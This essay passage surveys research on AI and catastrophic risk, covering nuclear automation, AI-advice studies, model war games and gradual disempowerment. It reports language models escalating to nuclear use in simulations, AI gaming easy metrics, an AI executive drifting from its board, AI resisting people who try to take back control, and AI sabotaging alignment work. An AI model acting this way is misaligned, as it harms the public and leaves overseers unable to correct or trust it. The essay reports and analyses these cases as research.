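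The dead hand therefore automated the assessment of whether the leadership had been destroyed, but left the final step in a launch decision to people. But those people would have been relatively junior and cut off from everyone else, with little to go on beyond the machine's readings.

The system was also meant to reduce the pressure to act quickly, since leaders who are sure that their country can retaliate after they are dead have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But automation adds the danger that a fault triggers the system. A government may also automate to frighten its rivals. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less opportunity to hold back.

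### When soldiers get advice from a machine

Armies already use AI to find targets faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. A team of 20 using it performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Commanders still make the decisions, so much depends on how critically they assess the system's output.

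Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

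People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25% for people with some background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the figures include changes after good advice as well as bad, so they don't measure automation bias directly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9% for the public. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that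 cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds.

This is evidence against the idea that soldiers will simply obey the machine. The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested. But they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar, and they faced no danger. In the easier rounds, they could also check the advice against a picture of the aircraft. A commander who receives a missile warning may have nothing comparable to check it against.

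Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army can rely too heavily on AI even if its soldiers have no automation bias, because its procedures may require them to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. They discuss Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected combatants. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to check each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. If so, better operator training would not have changed the error rate much, because the commanders had set it.

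In two earlier accidents, in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries killed three airmen from their own side. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to errors in the automated system and partly to an established practice of leaving it on automatic settings.

### Language models in simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight invented countries. The team tested five models, all now long out of date, and used the same model for every country in a game. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

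Payne tested newer models in 21 games between two nuclear-armed powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident, and told only that model.

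At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland or went further. The three models differed:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic attack or went further | Games in which its move was all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
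| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large tactical campaign in the other, and the accident rule raised both to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available.

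Deadlines made a large difference to how GPT-5.2 played. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and always lost. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. This suggests a model that seems cautious in ordinary tests may behave very differently when time is short. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The scenarios also gave the models reasons to escalate. In one, a rising power had an opportunity that might not come again.

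*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reached a less alarming result with a different method. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models each recommended one action from a fixed list. The team varied the country being advised and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22%.

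The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers while Payne counted whole games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The remaining gap between 47% and 95% probably comes from the design of the games, in which each side reacted to the other's attacks and tried to win.

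Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices. Jensen and colleagues mention an earlier US-China war game, run by Lamparth and colleagues without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Even so, a simulation cannot show what a president would do after hearing from advisers, allies and generals, or how someone who fears for their family would weigh a model's advice. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. These experiments are more useful as evidence about models that summarise intelligence or draft options for the people who make those decisions.

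When a model advises an officer, inconsistency may matter more than aggression. In the Jensen study, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer with time to ask only once would get a clear recommendation and might not realise that asking again could produce a different one.

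### How a race could bring war closer

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence would make war more likely in three ways.

A race speeds up the development of military AI, which leaves less time to make decisions in a crisis and makes it more tempting to hand those decisions to AI. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. They accept that AI could decide more rationally than people, but warn that it may miss things people grasp intuitively and that an enemy could manipulate it.

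A race would also make it harder to know who is stronger. Governments can count missiles and planes, but they cannot easily measure a rival's AI, and a secret cyberattack may already have disabled weapons that a government is relying on. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this kind of uncertainty can lead to war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won. If both think they have a 50% chance of winning, each expects 35 from war, so both would prefer to split the territory evenly. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 55, and no division of the territory can give both that much.

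The third danger is that a government will start a war because it fears a rival is close to a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be extraordinarily reckless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They also expect an AI race to increase the danger of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

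Much of this fear rests on the idea that AI could help one side destroy the other's nuclear weapons before they could be used. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Simple arithmetic supports him. If a country has 100 mobile missile launchers and an attacker has a 97% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each. However, this calculation treats the launchers as independent, and a cyberattack on a shared control system could disable many at once.

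A secure deterrent also gives leaders time, because a government whose submarines will survive an attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quicker to launch in a crisis. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason not to start a preventive war than as reassurance about false alarms.

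AI might also prevent wars that start by mistake. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it could help to monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement. A better warning system might have recognised the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) says that AI improves strategic warning but introduces new vulnerabilities. The benefit is easiest to secure when AI gives people extra evidence and they still have time to weigh it, but a military race encourages governments to use the time AI saves to act sooner.

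The Rendall paper strongly supports the claim that competition between states could cause a catastrophe without a rogue AI, but it offers no support for the claim that this is the more likely pathway. It treats loss of control to a superintelligence as a separate danger of the same competition, and calls any analysis that ignores that danger "drastically incomplete".

### What governments have promised

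Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear use in some form. Israel and North Korea are the exceptions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements, several of them made in connection with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT):

| State | Main statements | What they say |
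|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear policy review, 2022; NPT report, May 2026 | A human stays in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Paper with the US and UK, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
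| China | Affirmation with the US, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; people bear ultimate responsibility |
| Russia | NPT report, 2026 | Human judgement plays a decisive role, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Nuclear decisions remain under human control |
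| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations on military AI | Supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

None of these statements is a treaty. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on enforcing the principle.

The promises also differ in how much they cover. The American, British and French wording of 2022 includes the information that reaches a leader, so it could apply to an AI system that assesses warnings. In their 2024 affirmation, President Biden and President Xi mentioned only "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). A government could keep that promise while machines did everything up to the moment of decision. Even the dead hand would arguably have met that standard,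 because it left the final decision to officers in the bunker.

Presidents Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, as described in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was more general, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Their September summit had not produced a written promise about weapons either. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue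 on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a planned memorandum on military crisis communication, but nothing about who controls weapons.

Without a text, even the scope of the Shenzhen agreement is unclear. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as covering major military strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent's account of the agreement is much broader. Taken literally, it could rule out the automatic guns that many warships already use against incoming missiles, and neither country is likely to give those guns up.

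A written agreement would still be difficult to check. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell whether an officer studies an AI system's warning or approves it automatically, and a government could change the software after the inspectors left. Lin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons*, recognises this difficulty and recommends that states also limit their own use of AI. A country can do that without trusting its rivals, for example by requiring evidence from a second, independent kind of sensor before it acts on a warning. Its leaders would have to accept that waiting for this evidence would use some of the few minutes they have to decide.

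## How people could lose control without any AI rebelling

People could also lose control of their future slowly, without an attack or any AI disobeying its operators. In this scenario, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, human influence shrinks as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. If this could happen even with well-aligned AI, competition alone could cause an existential catastrophe, and the strong form of the claim would be easier to defend. Critics argue that the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge.

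### Getting what is easy to measure

Christiano set out an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). An AI system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping those that work. It cannot learn in this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result would show whether it had helped. Trial and error works best on goals that someone can measure soon, and AI makes it far more powerful. Christiano expects a widening gap between what people can measure and what they want:

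| Easy to measure | What people want |
|---|---|
| Fewer reported crimes | Fewer crimes |
| People say they are satisfied with their lives | People live good lives |
| Wealth on paper | Real control over resources |
| A person feels less uncertain | A person knows more |

Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and residents report 60% of them. The police could lower the reported figure from 6,000 to 4,800 by preventing 2,000 crimes, or by making crimes so tedious to report that residents report only 48% of them. A decent police chief would refuse the second method, but an AI system that searched thousands of strategies for the easiest way to lower the figure might well choose it, or something similar that nobody in the department would recognise.

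In Christiano's scenario, people notice some of these failures and choose better measures, which works for a while. But as the system grows more complex, people can no longer find the flaws themselves, so they give that job to AI too, which again pursues something measurable. Companies come to make their profits mostly by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors still own the companies, but their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Because people do get richer for a time, they may never agree that something has gone wrong.

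In his comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano explained that he was describing what happens if people fail to solve alignment, not a catastrophe caused by competition alone. He thought the slow phase might last only about a year before AI systems took control by force, and he had concentrated on it because it contained the last chances to change course. The AI in this phase is misaligned without necessarily resisting anyone, so it is not yet rogue. The essay's second part, about AI that seeks influence for itself, belongs to the rogue pathway.

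Carl Shulman, who worked on the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, doubted that the slow phase would be stable. He argued that people would immediately use fairly well-aligned AI to improve alignment further and undo most of the manipulation. If they had already lost the power to do that, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to something like 100 billion AI "employees". They would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI workforce would be strong enough to stop them. The second reason requires AI that acts against people's wishes, but the first applies even if every system is obedient, just as a bank that has dismissed its loan officers cannot quickly return to human judgement.

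### The production web

Critch tried to show that competition itself could be the danger. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story in which humanity dies out even though no single person, company or machine is responsible.

Technology firms sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon manages staff directly, and companies that rely on human managers fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and materials, trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace nearly all their workers, giving them generous retirement packages, and sell goods so cheaply that nobody can persuade a court that consumers have suffered. Even their directors cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or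 merely keep them content. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, society depends on them too much to shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

Critch then changes the details in two more versions, which end the same way as the first. In the second, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, which governments could achieve only through civil war.

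Critch calls this pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever people or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to leave the group. Similarly, making one company careful would not stop the production web, because another company would take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and help companies cooperate, as well as align individual systems.

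The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the walkers all want to reach the restaurant, while nobody in Critch's story wants to run out of oxygen. Something must prevent billions of people, and the AI systems that work for them, from agreeing to stop. Changing who automates first does not explain what prevents them.

### The board that stopped checking

In the discussion that followed the post, Christiano asked why the owners of these companies would end up with nothing if their AI systems were aligned with them. Critch replied with the example of a company whose automated chief executive is well aligned with its board, though not perfectly. It meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct its course. The directors find that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so they tell the executive to stop holding them and act on its own. It warns that its decisions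 will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the others kept their meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and Critch notes that competition law may make one harder to reach.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the executive makes 1,000 decisions a week and the directors would object to 20 of them. If the directors meet weekly, at most 20 bad decisions build up before someone can correct them. If they meet every 13 weeks, up to 260 build up, and by then many later decisions depend on them. If weekly meetings cost the company 3% of its sales, the directors see that loss in every report, but they have no figure for the harm from 260 slightly wrong decisions.

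The directors knowingly gave up a safeguard, so this is at least partly a governance failure. Christiano and Critch disagreed about the AI's part in it. Christiano considered the AI executive plainly misaligned. He argued that keeping an owner satisfied day to day while drifting further from what the owner wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He thought an aligned executive would tell the board where the company was heading. It would also have reason to approach other companies, since the catastrophe would ruin them all.

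Christiano also objected that living by human values takes too small a share of income to make a group lose a competition. Suppose the economy as a whole reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his argument. But the result depends on how much living well costs, and a group that had to spend half its income on it would keep only about 1% of its original share.

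Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that people could leave the problem of cooperation to aligned AI. Even systems that were bad at cooperating could design better ones. They would also have an incentive to make themselves more cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Shulman similarly argued that a handful of governments could force companies to slow down, and that their leaders would have a strong motive to act if truthful AI advisers told them everyone was about to die.

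Critch expected companies to deploy AI before it was reliable enough to take part in a worldwide economy that keeps humanity safe. They would wait only until it was reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, which is a lower standard. He also described how people could lose control even if AI did what its users wanted. Suppose a business culture focused only on growth develops in one country. It makes that country more productive, so a rival country allows a similar culture to grow. Each change is too small to make the two governments negotiate. Eventually, people who do not mind losing human control hold power, and their AI serves them faithfully. Christiano asked why such people would outcompete others who invested just as shrewdly but cared about human welfare. Critch answered that copying the growth-focused culture would be the easiest way to gain influence, but this assumes that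 the culture already has an advantage.

Critch and Christiano disagreed more deeply about the word "aligned". Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree and thought Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. 1 to the power of a million is still 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

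The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on strong assumptions. Each of the million steps has to remove the same fraction of the remaining alignment, and nobody can ever restore any of it. If people restored full alignment after every 1,000 steps, it would never fall below 90%. The errors also have to point in the same direction. A million errors of 0.0001 each, added together, would total 100 if they all pointed the same way, but typically only about 0.1 if their directions were random. Competition could create both of Critch's conditions by pushing every company's errors towards speed and by leading boards to cancel the meetings where they would correct them. The calculation illustrates his argument but is not independent evidence for it.

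Another participant suggested that the main cause of the failure depends on how hard the corrections are. If a small team could complete one in a couple of days, the executive starts out only slightly misaligned, and the main failure is the board's decision to stop making corrections. If each correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the failure looks more like an unsolved technical problem. The story is also less likely if corrections are easy, because a board gains little by skipping them.

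In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out against its will. He gave a takeover by a single power at most about a 3% chance. These estimates are one of the clearest statements in favour of the strong form, but they do not quite separate governance failure from rogue AI. As Shulman pointed out, a rebellion could involve AI systems from several companies or countries, and might then fall within Critch's 10%.

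### Economy, culture and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the fullest argument that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to keep people in control. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population fed and educated. AI that could do the work would remove this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may be the more important protection, and that people underestimate it because they have never lived without it.

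In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI replaced most labour, people would lose their main source of income and with it much of their power to decide what companies produce. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, since a company that kept strict human oversight would fall behind. Expectations could speed up the change, because students and employers have little reason to invest in a skill they think AI will soon replace. Fewer people then acquire the skill, and the need for AI grows.

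People could become richer and still lose influence. Suppose their combined income doubles from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 10,000. They are better off, but they direct only 2% of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford what they need to survive.

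Culture has had a similar protection, because ideologies need people to believe in them and pass them on, and those that destroyed their followers tended to disappear. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep a harmful idea going without human followers. As an early and minor example, the paper describes "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists published its conversations, which became training data for later models. A few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The case shows that AI training can preserve behaviour nobody chose, although people did most of the spreading.

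Governments depend on people for taxes and for staff, who sometimes refuse orders. With AI soldiers, police and officials, a government could ignore protests that would once have brought it down. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and often listen to them less. The comparison is suggestive but disputed. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. In a 2011 study that followed countries over many decades, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for natural resources to promote dictatorship. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, so they don't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

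The paper's most useful point is that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the government. People would have enough to live on, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Similarly, giving the government power to protect culture from AI would also give it more power over what people think. Both remedies rely on one institution to correct another, which it can do only while it still serves people itself.

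Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of control. They identify real incentives but do not measure how strong those incentives are compared with people's wish to stay in control.

### Small harms and a final shock

The changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be permanent without any dramatic event, while Kasirzadeh expects accumulated damage to end in a collapse. In her main illustration, set in 2040, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch everyone, and few people trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that can no longer cooperate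 drift into wars.

In her account, a healthy society could survive the attack, but this one has lost its capacity to recover. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly harm can travel, but it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because the same connections also helped countries share vaccines and resume trade.

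The scenario also supports the governance-failure account somewhat indirectly, because someone organises the cyberattack that delivers the final shock, which looks like malicious use. Weak institutions and competition between rival blocs still help to explain why the attack does so much damage. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, which fits the slow weakening better than the attack. Chin's model, which follows the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, implies that much of the protection has to come after deployment, from managing how AI enters society and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

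The sociological objection is that people in these scenarios resist too little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as workers organising, voters changing their minds, and countries adopting AI at different speeds. People also react to what they expect, just as customers who believe a bank is about to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

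This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people lose control without a struggle, but the scenarios contain more resistance than it implies. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest at length and argue that AI could make it ineffective. It is unclear how strong resistance would be while it could still succeed. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect some, but they are not entirely reassuring, since a violent conflict over AI could also be a catastrophe.

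### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, made the most detailed case against the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would unless AI were misaligned.

Davidson's economic argument is that people can have an income without wages. If AI does all the work and earns nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and capable AI can invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. Suppose an economy produces 1,000, of which 600 goes to AI systems as wages and 400 to human owners. A 50% tax on the wages would leave people with 700. The 2% share in the earlier example would therefore require AI to own most of the capital, or to spend people's money in ways they would reject. Davidson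 sees no reason why competition would lead to AI owning the capital, but he expects the income to go to a small fraction of humanity.

People with money would also shape culture, because they would decide what to pay for. Davidson admits that AI could exploit their weaknesses, as social media already does. But he expects people who fall for this to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are flourishing.

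As for the state, he asks how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies would lose power. Only a few dozen people would have to coordinate, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If alignment were solved, truthful AI advisers could also warn them that their current course would end in disaster, and a leader who wanted to stay in power would have a selfish reason to listen.

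Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might give them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. He thinks a slow process would leave time to respond, with help from AI. And he doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for years while millions of fast-thinking systems worked on alignment. The systems would either make steady progress or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would be the rogue pathway.

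He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. He spent only a couple of days on his notes and calls them very rough.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the opposing case and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries, and misaligned AI that does not seek power gives its users a large advantage. People justify using it by telling themselves that an AI's own projects may be a good use of resources, or that the distant future does not matter. Companies sell them AI that plays down the danger, because that is what customers want to hear. Truthful advice is available, but most people ignore it. This scenario weakens his argument about advisers, though the AI in it is still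 misaligned.

Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* have answered similar criticisms in online discussions of the paper. One reply is that companies and governments will mostly align AI with institutions, not with individual people. A chief executive or prime minister already has to serve the needs of an organisation, and one who refuses may lose the job. AI that faithfully pursued a company's growth could keep doing so after its leaders no longer wanted it. The critics respond that shareholders and directors also want to keep their power, and would check whether a new arrangement threatened it before agreeing. That seems right for a single, obvious transfer of power, but less convincing when a board gives up control gradually by cancelling one meeting at a time.

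Another reply is that rivals may knowingly accept a risk of misalignment. Suppose an aligned AI tells its operators that it can build a successor that would beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Operators who fear defeat might say yes. If they accept the same risk seven times, the chance that every successor is aligned is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Truthful advice does not prevent this, because the operators already know the odds. However, the calculation assumes the risk stays the same, and Davidson expects aligned systems to get better at aligning their successors.

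A critic in the same discussions estimated how much caution lowers a company's chance of winning a race. Suppose two companies are racing, and the careful one is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If it stops for a month to work on alignment, it wins only if it began more than a month ahead, which has a one in three chance. If the month's work succeeds half the time, the chance that it wins with an aligned system is one in six. If alignment were already solved, that chance would be one in two. The critic thinks a company would face this disadvantage only once, while the paper's defenders expect it to recur with each new generation of AI.

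These replies make the paper's warning more plausible but weaken its claim to describe a separate danger. Repeated 90% gambles end with people releasing misaligned AI under pressure, so they belong in the mixed category. Davidson's estimate also does not compare governance failure with rogue AI, because it counts concentration of power separately. Competition could also concentrate power without anyone planning it. If a few dozen people kept control forever, everyone else would have lost it. Whether to call that an existential catastrophe depends on whether "humanity's control" means control by some humans or by most.

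### Early measurements

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of the economy belongs to AI, what share of large corporate decisions AI makes, and how much of what people watch and read comes from AI. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to the first steps of their argument, but not to the later ones.

Evidence on how AI has affected work is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that after generative AI came into wide use, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. AI has become much more capable since both studies collected their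 data. Even the American result is about employment, which is at most indirect evidence about who controls the economy.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their values or leading them to actions they would not otherwise choose. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. The proportion of conversations with some potential for disempowerment grew over time. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

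The study measured possible effects on individuals, and most people who take poor relationship advice keep their vote and their savings. Its most relevant finding is that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trained its models for high ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to, which is the mechanism Christiano described in 2019. Competition would strengthen the incentive to train this way, because a rival could attract users with a more pleasing model.

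## Whether companies and states can agree to slow down

Governance failure is less likely to lead to catastrophe if companies or governments can stop a race once they see where it is heading. An agreement to slow down will last only if both sides believe in the danger, each can check what the other is doing, and whoever breaks the agreement loses something by it.

The earlier example of two firms racing for a prize of 100 shows how these conditions depend on one another. A firm that stopped being careful while its rival stayed careful gained 15.4. To deter that, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 15.4. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of 31 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 154, which is larger than the prize. A firm that thought a catastrophe impossible would expect to gain 30 by cheating, so the penalty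 would have to be about twice as large in each case.

### When two firms can hold each other back

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed pace between zero and one, so it falls behind if either firm keeps racing. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

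The size of the risk determines whether racing or pacing is stable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 100% a year, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at 90%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 5%.

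- **Risk below 5% a year.** Pacing costs the firms more in lost growth than it saves them in danger. Racing pays better even for the two of them together, so permanent pacing is not stable.
- **Risk between 5% and 50% a year.** Pacing and racing are both stable, and each firm does best by matching its rival.
- **Risk above 50% a year.** A firm that slows to the safe pace gives up half of its own 100% growth. The danger now outweighs even that, so a leading firm would ease off for a while although its rival kept racing, and only pacing remains stable.

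An agreement could make the most difference in the middle range. If the risk is 10% a year and the firms discount future profits at 20% a year, pacing together is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm, and racing together is worth 5. A firm that paces while its rival races gets only 1.4. Both would rather pace together than race, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Once both are pacing, each keeps to it because it knows that speeding up would set off a race.

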